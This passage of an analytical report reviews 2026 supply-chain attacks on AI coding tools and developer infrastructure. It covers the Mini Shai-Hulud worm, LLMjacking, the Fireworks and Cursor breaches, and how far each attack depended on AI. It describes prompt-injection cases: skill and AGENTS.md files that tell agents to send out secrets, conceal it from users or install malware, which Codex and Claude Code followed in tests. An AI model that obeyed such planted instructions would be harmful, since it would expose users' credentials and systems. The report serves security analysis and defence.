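| Guardrails AI | 1 on PyPI | Checking what AI models produce |
| Others, including the search engine OpenSearch | About 60 | Various |

Only five of these packages, about 3%, are clearly AI tooling, and a few of the others may be too. UiPath's products increasingly include AI agents, and counting all its packages as AI tooling would raise the share to about 40%. That would be misleading if most of them have nothing to do with agents.

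Either percentage is weak evidence of what the attacker wanted, because after the first 42 packages the worm could infect only what its victims were able to publish. Mistral AI, a French AI company, was probably affected because a developer there used software that depended on TanStack. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says that the incident involved one developer's device and did not affect the company's wider infrastructure.

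The malicious Mistral packages on npm did not work because their setup script pointed to a missing file. The PyPI package did work, and when a Linux program loaded it, the package downloaded and ran a credential stealer called transformers.pyz, which shares its name with a popular AI library. Each set of packages was available for roughly three hours. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the PyPI version bypassed Mistral's normal release pipeline, which used Trusted Publishing, so another way of publishing must have remained open.

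Later waves also mostly hit ordinary software. According to the security company Armor, on May 19 the worm took 22 minutes to infect 317 packages from AntV, which makes charting tools. Microsoft later analysed a variant in more than 400 npm packages from unrelated publishers. The best known of these, such as keyv and flat-cache, help programs store data.

### The theft from GitHub

The most prominent victim of the May wave was GitHub. On May 18 the company discovered that attackers had compromised an employee's computer through a malicious Visual Studio Code extension. The attackers copied internal repositories containing GitHub's own code and claimed to have about 3,800 of them, a number that GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) calls "directionally consistent" with its findings.

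The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) traces the theft to the attack on TanStack, which had led to the compromise of an Nx developer's computer. The attackers then published a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension for Nx, and a GitHub employee installed it. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) attributes the theft to TeamPCP.

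GitHub found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' repositories, though some of the internal repositories contained excerpts from support conversations. The company replaced its most important credentials within about a day. The following week it replaced the key that customers who run GitHub on their own servers use to verify that an update is genuine.

This was probably the most serious breach of the campaign, and no part of it depended on AI. The attackers needed only an infected package and an extension with the same access as the editor. The AI developers OpenAI and Mistral were also victims of the TanStack compromise, but so was Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the intruders got into the company's GitHub environment but not its customers'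 live systems.

### What the worm gained from configuration files

Claude Code can run a command when a session starts, a feature that the malicious skill project-init had already abused. Developers set the command in `settings.json`, under SessionStart. They use it to prepare a project, load credentials or check that they have the right versions of their tools, according to the security company Tenable. Visual Studio Code can similarly run a task when someone opens a folder.

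Suppose the worm infects the computer of a developer who can change a company's project. It adds a small script to the project and changes both settings files so that they run it. A colleague then downloads the latest version of the project and starts Claude Code.

According to Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, the script would then download Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and use it to start a credential stealer that reads more than 80 environment variables and 130 file locations. Nothing appears in the colleague's terminal. The colleague has never installed the infected package, so checking the computer for it would find nothing.

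Claude Code's folder trust prompt may stop someone who has just copied a stranger's project. It probably offers less protection to a colleague who already trusts a project and receives the new settings in a routine update.

The coding agents' configuration files could restart the worm after the victim had deleted the package. In most earlier npm attacks, the malware ran once, during installation. Tenable found that the worm also searched the home folder for settings files it recognised, so it was not limited to files inside projects.

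The files were also easy to overlook because they sit in hidden folders that coding tools create, and developers have little reason to read them. In September, Google described the technique as a way for malware to blend in with the ordinary files on a developer's machine.

Most importantly, Mini Shai-Hulud could reach people who worked on an infected project, as well as those who installed an infected package. Shai-Hulud could spread only through installation. The new route has mattered more since July, when npm stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default. That change would block the attack's usual first step, including in the variant Microsoft analysed, but it does not affect a settings file already in a project.

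Attackers had other ways to restart malware before coding agents existed, and some of the attacks already described used them:

| Where the malware hides | What starts it | Does it normally reach colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell start-up file, as in the Nx attack | Opening a terminal | No |
| Python `.pth` file, as in the LiteLLM attack | Starting Python | No |
| GitHub runner, as in Shai-Hulud 2.0 | A command from the attacker | No |
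| Visual Studio Code task | Opening the project | Yes |
| Claude Code settings in a project | Starting a session | Yes |

The Nx malware used the start-up file only for sabotage. It could also have used the file to restart a credential stealer, but only on that machine, because people do not normally share their start-up files. Project settings are more useful to a worm because developers share them so that everyone on a team has the same setup.

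But Visual Studio Code's tasks have the same advantage and do not involve AI, so Claude Code's settings gave the worm another place to hide rather than a new kind of attack. The step passes the replacement test because Claude Code runs the command itself, as any program with such a feature would, and the language model does not have to read or approve it.

The files also make the clean-up harder. Microsoft found that the worm wrote them to several branches of a repository, so deleting them from the main branch may not be enough. In some cases the malware also installed a program that monitored a stolen GitHub token and was designed to destroy data if the token was revoked. Revoking tokens had worked best after the Nx attack. Microsoft advised victims of this variant to replace their credentials from a clean computer.

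### Instructions that a model would have to follow

Some configuration files do depend on the model. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) separates files that make a tool execute something from files that tell an agent how to behave. One example is a skill that directed the agent to send API keys and other secrets to an outside address, described this as "maintenance", and told the agent not to mention it to the user. The skill had been in VirusTotal's collection for nearly two months without any antivirus program flagging it.

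An attack that uses that file fails the replacement test, because an ordinary program could not interpret the request. However, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra of Google do not report that anyone's agent followed the request.

They also found two settings files that redirected Claude Code's traffic from Anthropic to little-known companies. Whoever ran those services could read the user's prompts and source code, and could perhaps send back harmful instructions. These files may not have been attacks. One address, api.kiro.cheap, suggests a reseller of cut-price AI access, and some users may have chosen it deliberately.

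It is harder to tell which type of file Google meant when it described Dustmaker, a credential stealer used by TeamPCP, in a report on September 8. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, writes that the malware used configuration files to push AI assistants into running the attacker's scripts. Techzine's *Google* says that the files instruct the assistant to run those scripts. Both descriptions could mean either a written request to the model or an automatic command like the one in Claude Code's settings.

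Dustmaker is probably Google's name for Mini Shai-Hulud or a close relative. It hides files in the folders used by Claude Code, Visual Studio Code and Cursor, and it takes identity tokens from build pipelines to publish packages with valid provenance. Mini Shai-Hulud did nearly all of this in April and May.

There is no well-documented case of a coding agent infecting someone through one of these files. Sonar and Microsoft explain what the files can do, but neither identifies a victim whose computer was infected by opening a project. Such infections could easily go unnoticed, since the malware shows nothing on the screen and a victim may also have installed an infected package. There is even less evidence that a model obeyed a malicious instruction in one of these files. The worm certainly wrote the files, but how much they helped it spread is unknown.

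A possible exception is the attack on SAP. Mend's *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* (2026) claims that the attackers used an AI coding assistant's own access to GitHub to add malicious code to a company's repository, which it calls a first for a supply chain attack. Even if this is right, the attackers may only have used the assistant's permissions, which would be ordinary credential theft. An AI's name on a change also does not prove that the AI made it, since the TanStack attack used a false "claude" identity.

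One feature of Dustmaker clearly depends on AI. The attackers put text about extreme security breaches at the top of their JavaScript files, hoping a language model checking the code would refuse to continue. As with FRUITSHELL, the target is a defender's AI rather than a coding agent. The accounts of Google's report do not say whether the text fooled any scanner.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports Google's broader conclusion from these attacks, that TeamPCP "primarily targets AI environments and software dependencies" to gain access. But "software dependencies" covers almost any package, and most of the packages infected in May were not AI software. There is better evidence that the group wanted what AI tools contain, because Google saw it collect credentials for these tools and sell the credentials to other criminals.

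### Copies of the worm and a North Korean campaign

TeamPCP's malware became available as open source, which makes later attacks harder to attribute. Google expected other criminals to imitate it. By then there were already several variants, including one called Miasma and the one that Microsoft analysed in more than 400 packages. Microsoft did not say who was behind that attack. It could have been TeamPCP or someone who had downloaded the code, and a familiar message in the malware is no longer enough to identify the attacker.

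If other groups did copy the worm, attacks that write to agents' configuration files would be recurring in the sense that several independent groups had carried them out. But this would be weaker evidence of interest in AI than it seems, because anyone who reuses the whole program gets the Claude Code feature whether or not they care about it.

North Korean groups also attacked open-source software in these months, mostly by other methods. In August, Amazon attributed attacks on open-source packages to one such group. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* describes how a group called BlueNoroff took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a library for sending web requests, and used it to distribute malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Axios is not AI software, but it has over 100 million downloads a week, about five times the combined total for the packages that Shai-Hulud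 2.0 infected, so the attackers could reach a huge number of developers without a worm.

Another North Korean group, Void Dokkaebi, spread malware through projects that it presented as tests for job applicants. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a file that closely resembles those used in such campaigns. It was in the Cursor settings subfolder of a folder named "coding-challenge", and would download and run code when someone opened the project. Someone submitted it to VirusTotal on March 19, almost six weeks before the attack on SAP. The file used much the same trick as Mini Shai-Hulud, but its maker relied on persuading a person to open the project.

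Trend Micro says that these groups steal mainly to fund the North Korean state, and it links probable North Korean hackers to a $285 million cryptocurrency theft. A developer's computer is worth attacking for that purpose whether or not it has a coding agent.

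## September to December 2026: stolen AI credentials and the Cursor marketplace attack

By autumn 2026, criminals were doing a busy trade in stolen access to AI models. The attacker who broke into LiteLLM in October was looking for AI keys. Other thieves that autumn took coding assistants' login files and companies' own models.

### LLMjacking from 2024 to 2026

AI providers usually charge for each request, so in LLMjacking the owner of a stolen account pays for whatever the thief runs. The security company Sysdig modelled the name on cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

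The first reports appeared in May 2024. GBHackers (2024) described thieves who got cloud credentials through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models. The victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. At first, thieves used only models the victim had already switched on. According to CyberInsider, they later began switching on models themselves, which raised the possible cost to more than $100,000 a day. Activity jumped in July 2024. On July 11 alone, thieves sent over 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

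By the end of 2025, criminals had organised this into a business. The AI security company Pillar Security investigated an operation it named Bizarre Bazaar, which searched the internet for poorly protected AI and MCP servers, checked which ones worked and sold access to them. Techzine reports that the company's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. These were attempts on decoys, so they don't show how many real companies paid for someone else's AI use.

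In September 2026 Google reported that the average price of stolen AI accounts on criminal marketplaces had more than doubled that year. Mitchell lists Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin among the services in demand. Rising prices suggest that buyers wanted more accounts than thieves could supply. But prices are a poor measure of the number of thefts, and part of the increase may have come from more expensive subscriptions.

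Google also described an intruder who used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account. The intruder switched on the cloud provider's AI services, installed tools for accessing models and rented computing power, then asked for a larger allowance of graphics processors to keep running AI workloads. In *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Morris calls the result "subsidized AI infrastructure".

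The company in this example may not have been using AI in its cloud account, since the intruder had to switch the services on. Criminals can therefore seek access to AI without attacking AI tooling. The attackers who targeted Ray did the reverse, breaking into AI servers and using them to mine cryptocurrency.

### Bills of up to $1 million

On November 2, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on cases that Google's Mandiant had handled that year. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves. These are probably among the worst cases, because a company with a small unexplained bill has little reason to hire Mandiant.

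The thieves usually started with an API key or a stolen cloud login, then looked for more credentials and permissions inside the victim's systems. Some also exploited flaws in software that routes requests to AI models.

Google found that some groups specialised in breaking in, while others, which it calls "LLM Mixers", made money from the access. A mixer is in effect an AI gateway for criminals, which combines many stolen accounts and sells access to their models. It passes each customer's request to a model through one of the accounts, and the account's owner gets the bill. With many accounts, a mixer can presumably keep operating when one victim cancels a key.

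Some buyers may have wanted stolen accounts for anonymity as well as cheap access. Google says that campaigns to copy the behaviour of its models, some involving more than 100 million prompts, used compromised credentials and fraudulent accounts to hide who was behind them.

Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking. If Google is right, they will have more reason to look for AI credentials, although their methods may stay the same. Stealing a key and running up a bill passes the replacement test, because it works with any service that charges for use.

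### Malware and AI agents that look for AI keys

Thieves also began writing malware to steal developers' AI logins. Google observed that some operators of infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other secrets from infected computers, had started taking coding assistants' configuration files. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists new versions of one infostealer, Aoki, in October. They took login and session files from popular coding assistants. A thief could use these files to spend the developer's AI allowance and possibly to reach the code and cloud services connected to the assistant.

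The tracker also lists an earlier case, codexui-android, an npm package offered as a tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The package had over 29,000 downloads a week and stole Codex login tokens for a month before it was exposed in June. Its author had to know where Codex stored those tokens. Malware that copies every environment variable, like the fake DeepSeek packages of 2025, doesn't require that knowledge, so it is weaker evidence of interest in AI.

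In another theft, reported on October 19, attackers took keys from an online service instead of from files on laptops. The service, OpenCode Console, is connected with the coding agent OpenCode and stored OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. About 1.4% of its users had keys exposed. Some found charges of more than $1,000 the next morning, and some had their projects suspended.

Attackers also used AI agents to find these keys. On November 16, The Hacker News reported that Amazon had discovered a campaign in which agents looked for weaknesses in LiteLLM, One API, Dify and other AI applications exposed to the internet, trying to steal the AI provider keys stored inside. The attackers clearly chose their targets for these keys, but it is less clear that TeamPCP did so when it attacked LiteLLM in March.

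In September, Google described a server used to manage over 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Google did not say what share were AI keys. The criminals who built such systems may have valued AI keys highly and still collected everything else they found.

### Theft of models and research

Some attackers wanted AI research more than computing power. A Chinese state espionage group that Google calls UNC6508 sought proprietary AI research from academic, medical and military institutions in North America, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is good evidence that the group was interested in AI, but not that it attacked AI tooling, since it could have stolen the research from an ordinary file server.

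Between April and June, criminals also stole models, prompts, skills and source code from organisations in North America and Europe, and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. In one case they took a healthcare organisation's AI model along with its drug research, which suggests they were not interested only in AI. In another they took prompts, source code and passwords from a company that generates media with AI. An AI company may well pay to keep its models or prompts private.

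PointGuard AI reports that in April a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected users, so the group could not have bought access. The group used a contractor's stolen login and worked out the right web addresses from data exposed in a breach at another AI supplier.

### The breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open AI models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. On October 6 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to read secrets, including API keys, that customers had stored for evaluating models. At first Fireworks said it had no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' models or datasets (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

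In a second intrusion on October 24, the attacker got into Fireworks' development machines through the company that hosted them and ran an unauthorised workload, which led to further loss of customer data. Fireworks hired Unit 42 to investigate and published a broader account of the damage on November 9. The attacker had taken billing information and, from a limited number of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A Chinese news report, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), adds that Fireworks had no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs from its service for running models.

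Three well-known companies traced losses to Fireworks:

| Company | Data affected | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Drivers' personal information, including driving licence details | At least 7,870 people in three US states |
| Notion | Transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant | Under 1% of workspaces |
| Cursor | Records of coding-agent sessions, followed by internal data | Under 0.05% of users had session records exposed |

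The figure for Uber comes from Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), which adds up notices to state authorities. The attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to enter a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts did not go off.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows how long it took to determine what the attacker had taken. On November 2 Fireworks told Notion about a small dataset that turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customers' data might also be involved. Most of the affected transcripts had no label identifying the author or workspace, but a transcript can still contain a name or password that someone typed. Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into its assistant.

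Fireworks blamed a well-known criminal group that makes money from LLMjacking (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). If that is correct, a group that sells AI access also got driving licences and private conversations, because Fireworks' customers had given the company access to them. But Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first got credentials, and David notes that no company has confirmed that a single intrusion led to all three losses.

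The case resembles the Drift theft of 2025, in which an attacker used one supplier to reach many companies' data. In a similar case in April, attackers used a stolen login from an employee of Context AI, a small AI company, to get into the web hosting company Vercel. Context AI's tool had been given unusually broad access to Vercel's systems. The attackers offered the stolen data for sale at $2 million. All three suppliers were attractive targets because of the access their customers had given them, which attackers could use without fooling a language model.

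### From old agent sessions to a false Claude Code extension

Cursor was the only one of the three whose own users then received malware. On November 13 the company published a detailed account, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, which describes this chain:

1. The attacker got an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. It opened a storage area that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks, but allowed the holder only to read files.
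2. The attacker copied records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. These came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to use them for training models.
3. A small number of the records contained credentials that Cursor had not removed. The attacker used some of these to enter online tools that Cursor used in its own work.
4. Those tools gave the attacker archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some agent conversations and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
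5. On October 29 the attacker used another stolen credential to place false copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace.

Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX and serves stored copies to users. The attacker changed only the stored copies, so the genuine extension on Open VSX remained clean.

The fake copies appeared under Anthropic's verified name, and one researcher published a post titled "Anthropic hacked". An Anthropic employee replied that nobody had compromised the company's systems or its staff's laptops. The attacker did not need to compromise either, because someone who could write to the cache could replace an extension without logging in as its publisher.

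The false versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, were available for about 11 hours, from 02:27 to 13:35 Pacific time, according to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Cursor says at most 5,000 users received them. Many may have received them without requesting an update, since Cursor updates extensions automatically by default.

According to Cursor, fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed in the session records, while fewer than 0.05% of users had any session records exposed. Even these small percentages can matter, because the attacker needed only a few working credentials to continue.

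Cursor says the attacker did not reach customers' code repositories, the systems that run its product, or prompts and code from users in Privacy Mode. The attacker also had no access to the separate system Cursor uses to release its app. That limited the damage, because a malicious app update could have reached many more people than one extension did.

Cursor doesn't say when it discovered the intrusion, but it describes discovering it and starting to cancel credentials before it describes the false extension. If events happened in that order, the attacker still had a working credential after the clean-up began, as attackers did at Trivy and Checkmarx earlier in the year. Cursor later replaced all the credentials used in its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think were stolen. It last saw the attacker on November 1, when it blocked an attempt to get in.

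### What analysts found in the extension

*Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) analysed the malware for Phorion, a Mac security company. The attacker had added code to the beginning of the extension's main file. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, even if the user never opened Claude Code.

The code tried to give the attacker lasting access to the computer through SSH, the system for logging in to machines remotely. It added the attacker's key to the user's list of accepted keys and tried to turn on the computer's SSH service. Then it tried to open a connection from the computer to the attacker's server. The attacker could log in through this connection even if a firewall blocked incoming ones, as firewalls often do.

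This probably failed on most computers. On a Mac, the code first checked whether remote login was off, which an ordinary user isn't allowed to do, so the Mac returned an error message. Because the message didn't contain the word "Off", the code treated remote login as already on and never tried to enable it. On Windows, the code sent its setup command to a program that standard Windows computers don't have. The malware also had instructions for Linux, but Cursor says only the Windows and Mac versions of the extension were affected.

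A Mac that already allowed remote login was still at risk. On other machines, the attacker's key and start-up settings could remain and take effect if the user later enabled remote login. Installing the next genuine version of the extension did not remove the key or the settings.

The malware also sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, the user's Git email address and the names of environment variables, but not their values. The variable names alone might show which machines held AI keys, because developers often choose obvious ones. That would help a group looking for accounts to resell, but it would also help any other attacker decide which computers to explore.

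This part of the attack did not use Claude. The attacker may have picked the extension because many developers had it, or because they expected those developers to have valuable AI accounts. The same code would have worked in an extension for any programming language.

### Why old agent sessions contained credentials

Most of the Cursor attack was ordinary. The attacker used an exposed key, searched the stolen data for credentials and replaced a file that people trusted. However, some of those credentials came from an unusual source.

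Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a program can't connect to its database. The agent may read the password from the project's `.env` file and run a command to test the connection. The password is then in the session record, even though the developer never typed it into the conversation. If the company keeps the record to train models, the password may remain there for a long time. If the company also shares the record with a supplier, someone could steal the password from the supplier too.

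Cursor does not say whose sessions contained the credentials for its internal tools. The sessions probably belonged to its own employees, who would have had reason to use those credentials while working with Cursor's agent.

The key Cursor had issued to Fireworks could only read files, but those files contained credentials for other systems, which were enough to start a much larger intrusion.

This step still passes the replacement test. An ordinary program that recorded the same files and commands would create the same risk, and the Drift attacker had already searched support requests for passwords. But AI companies have more reason to keep such complete records of a developer's work, because they can use the records to improve their models. The risk therefore comes partly from how companies build AI products.

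Thieves can look for the same records on developers' own machines. In September PointGuard AI listed infostealers that took coding agents' prompt histories as well as their login tokens. Removing credentials before storing the records would help, but Cursor's redaction missed some. The company responded in part by scanning more widely for secrets in its code and other internal data.

### Langflow again

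In October attackers were exploiting a new flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents. Criminals had used Langflow to spread Flodrix in 2025. The new flaw was in the settings for MCP servers, which include the command that starts a server on the same machine. Langflow let users enter harmful commands there.

Any logged-in user could therefore run code on the server. Because the new flaw required a login, unlike the one exploited in 2025, it should have been harder to use on a well-protected server. Decoy servers still recorded more than 1,700 attempts, in which attackers looked for secret keys and administrators' passwords.

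CISA's definition of exploitation includes attempts against decoys. Such attempts don't show that anyone broke into a real company, and a few automated attackers could account for most of the 1,700. The attackers behind these attempts wanted credentials, whereas the Flodrix group used Langflow servers to flood websites with traffic.

Other AI programs had similar problems. In April researchers described a flaw in Flowise, another program for building AI workflows, that let a logged-in user add an MCP server with a command of their choice. In June PointGuard AI reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM that also let logged-in users run commands. The spread of MCP has given developers a new place to make this mistake, but the mistake passes the replacement test because any program that accepts commands in its settings has to control who can change them.

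### An instruction file meant for Codex

On October 22 the security company Forever Security described an attack that did depend on a language model. The company had found an agent configuration file named `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file was about 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines.

It instructed Codex to change its settings for the whole computer, connect to an MCP server chosen by the attacker and install a malicious npm package called function-color, which npm later removed.

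Forever Security did not know how the file had reached the computer. It pointed out that websites can save files to that folder without the user clicking anything or agreeing to a download. The file would do nothing until someone used Codex in that folder, and then only if the folder was trusted. A user who had worked there with Codex before would already have trusted the folder.

The company reproduced the attack on isolated machines, and Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator. The method was reliable under test conditions, but the tests do not measure how often it worked on computers where someone planted the file.

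The attack has only one known target and no known victim. Forever Security's product blocked the package before installation, which suggests that something on the customer's computer had tried to install it, most likely Codex. If so, this is better evidence of a real coding agent obeying a planted file than any of the worm attacks earlier in the year provided.

The attack fails the replacement test because an ordinary program would not carry out requests in a set of written guidelines. The last step, installing a malicious package, was familiar, but an attacker could use this method to get the agent to do it instead of persuading the developer.

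Forever Security also tested Claude Code with an instruction file that its researchers wrote themselves and had not seen in any real attack. Claude Code followed the file about half the time, changing its settings to send its traffic to the researchers' server. That exposed the user's login token, which a thief could use to take over the account. Forever Security does not think OpenAI or Anthropic has a flaw to patch, because developers expect coding agents to follow instruction files and browsers have long been able to save files to the Downloads folder.

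## How far the attacks differ from earlier attacks on developer tools

Attackers compromised ordinary developer tools long before coding agents became popular. Five such attacks, the latest in March 2025, make a useful baseline because many of their methods reappeared in the attacks on AI tooling.

### From XcodeGhost to tj-actions

In 2015, Chinese developers downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's program for building apps, from a file-sharing service because they found Apple's servers slow. The altered copies put malware called XcodeGhost into every iPhone app the developers built with them. Unit 42's *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that the malware collected details such as the device's name, language and network type. According to Apple emails in VICE's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*, 128 million people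 downloaded an infected app, though Apple said it had no information that anyone had used the malware to do harm.

In 2018 an attacker posing as a maintainer took over event-stream, a popular npm package, and added a malicious dependency. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code took effect only in the build process of Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet. From there it got into released versions of the wallet, where it looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and copied their private keys.

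Codecov makes a tool that measures how much of a program its tests cover. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), an attacker extracted a storage key from one of its public Docker images and used it to alter a script that customers ran in their build pipelines. From January 31 to April 1, 2021, the altered script sent the attacker the pipelines' environment variables, which often contain credentials.

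XZ Utils is a compression library that many Linux systems include. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that two versions contained a backdoor aimed at SSH servers, and thought the developer who added it was probably involved. Freund noticed the backdoor because logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted those versions, and Freund reported no thefts.

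In March 2025 an attacker with a stolen GitHub token redirected the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for build pipelines that over 23,000 repositories used. The new code printed each pipeline's credentials into its log, according to Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025). Endor Labs estimated that 218 repositories exposed secrets (cited in The Hacker News, 2025).

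The tj-actions attack is an imperfect baseline because, before the wider attack, the attacker targeted an AI tool. This was agentkit, a project from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets AI agents carry out blockchain transactions. Unit 42 found that the attacker got a token that allowed changes to agentkit, but could not use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages. The attacker had also copied two other Coinbase projects while preparing, which suggests an interest in Coinbase. The attacker may have chosen agentkit only because its pipeline used the add-on.

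Some of the later attacks closely resemble these five. The attackers who compromised Trivy in 2026 redirected version tags, as the tj-actions attacker had. The Cursor attacker, like the Codecov attacker, replaced a stored file that a trusted service delivered to users. The postmark-mcp server worked properly until its users trusted it, and then an update made it malicious, much as had happened with event-stream seven years earlier.

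### The replacement test, step by step

An attack of this kind has up to five steps:

- Entry: the attacker gets malicious material into something that victims trust.
- Execution: the material takes effect on a victim's machine.
- Collection: the attacker finds and copies what they want, or damages it.
- Spread: the attacker uses one victim to reach others.
- Profit: the attacker turns the result into money or some other benefit.

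In the table, a step passes if it would still work with an ordinary program in place of the AI product. A dash means the step did not happen or nobody has reported it.

| Incident | Entry | Execution | Collection or damage | Spread | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Passes | Passes | Fails | – | – |
| Nx | Passes | Passes | Mostly passes | Passes | – |
| Malicious skills | Passes | Doubtful | Passes | Almost none | Passes |
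| Cline | Probably fails | Passes | – | – | – |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | Passes | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| Cursor | Passes, with a doubt | Passes | Passes | – | – |

The Amazon Q attack differs from earlier attacks at the damage step because only a language model could have acted on the planted request to wipe the computer. The Nx malware's request to search for files also needed a language model, but the ordinary part of the script took nearly all the secrets, so its damage step was mostly like that of earlier attacks.

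Malicious skills listed fake prerequisites that included a command, and it is unclear whether a person or the agent ran it. "Almost none" under spread refers to the one skill that tried to recruit other agents, which would also fail.

Cline is listed as "probably" failing the test because nobody has direct proof that Claude followed the instructions in the malicious issue title. Mini Shai-Hulud's spread probably passes because Claude Code itself runs the command in its settings file, with no action needed from the model. It would fail if some versions relied on written instructions to the model, which is one possible reading of Google's description of Dustmaker.

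It is unclear how far the Cursor case differs from earlier attacks. The attacker found credentials in old agent sessions, and few ordinary programs have a reason to keep such complete records.

The failures also differ in how much the AI contributed. The Amazon Q and Nx attackers could have written the deletion or the search as ordinary commands, and the attackers who wrote malicious skills could have put their code in a script, as some did. Cline is the only one of the seven where the model appears to have given the attacker access they did not already have.

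Better records would resolve the uncertainty in some of these cells. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reports on compromised agents include the agent's full message history and every tool it used, and that they distinguish the autonomy the agent was allowed from the autonomy it exercised during the incident. Records like these from OpenClaw users would show whether the agent or the person ran the malicious command.

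### The case that little is new

Google Threat Intelligence Group made the best-known version of this argument in May 2026. It described the attackers' methods as traditional and wrote that the attackers had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" against the core security of the most advanced AI models. Instead, they were tampering with the libraries, connectors and skills around the models.

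Google sees these incidents first-hand because its Mandiant staff respond to many of them, but it also sells a frontier model, so it has some interest in describing such models as resilient. Google does not define "core security logic" in its report. It does describe attackers getting past models' refusals by posing as security experts, so the phrase must mean something narrower than a model's ability to refuse.

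An attacker may not need to defeat a model's core security. The person who posted the malicious issue title on Cline's project only had to make a request that the bot would treat as part of its task. Google's observation is therefore consistent with attacks that depend on fooling a model, although Google reported few of them.

In the same report, Google calls the AI software ecosystem a "primary target for exploitation", so it does not rule out that attackers are particularly interested in AI. Its evidence is mostly about attackers' methods, and attackers may use the same methods against a new kind of target.

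Pustozerova and colleagues offer an economic explanation. They write that attackers "overwhelmingly prefer" cheap, reliable methods such as stealing passwords, phishing and tampering with the supply chain over elaborate attacks tuned to one model. They cite two studies, but neither supports the whole claim.

The first is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues. It is about fooling classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as real and fraudulent websites. Researchers often fool a classifier by calculating small changes to an input that will make the model misclassify it. The calculation can use the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input.

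Apruzzese and colleagues found no real attacks of this kind in the AI Incident Database. They then got data from a security company whose system used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the system had given uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

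They also studied a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The third-placed team submitted its solution first, however, and the winners submitted theirs last. Counting attempts therefore measured only part of the effort, because it left out people's time.

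This is good evidence that simple tricks can fool a classifier. It does not compare attacks on models with credential theft or supply chain compromise, and it predates the coding agents of 2025. The researchers end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The other study, *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many happened because organizations neglected ordinary security practices. That fits the incidents of 2025 and 2026, in which companies left permanent tokens in pipelines or failed to cancel stolen ones. But according to the study, published reports omit information needed to investigate attackers' motives, so these 32 incidents are too few and too poorly documented to establish what attackers overwhelmingly prefer.

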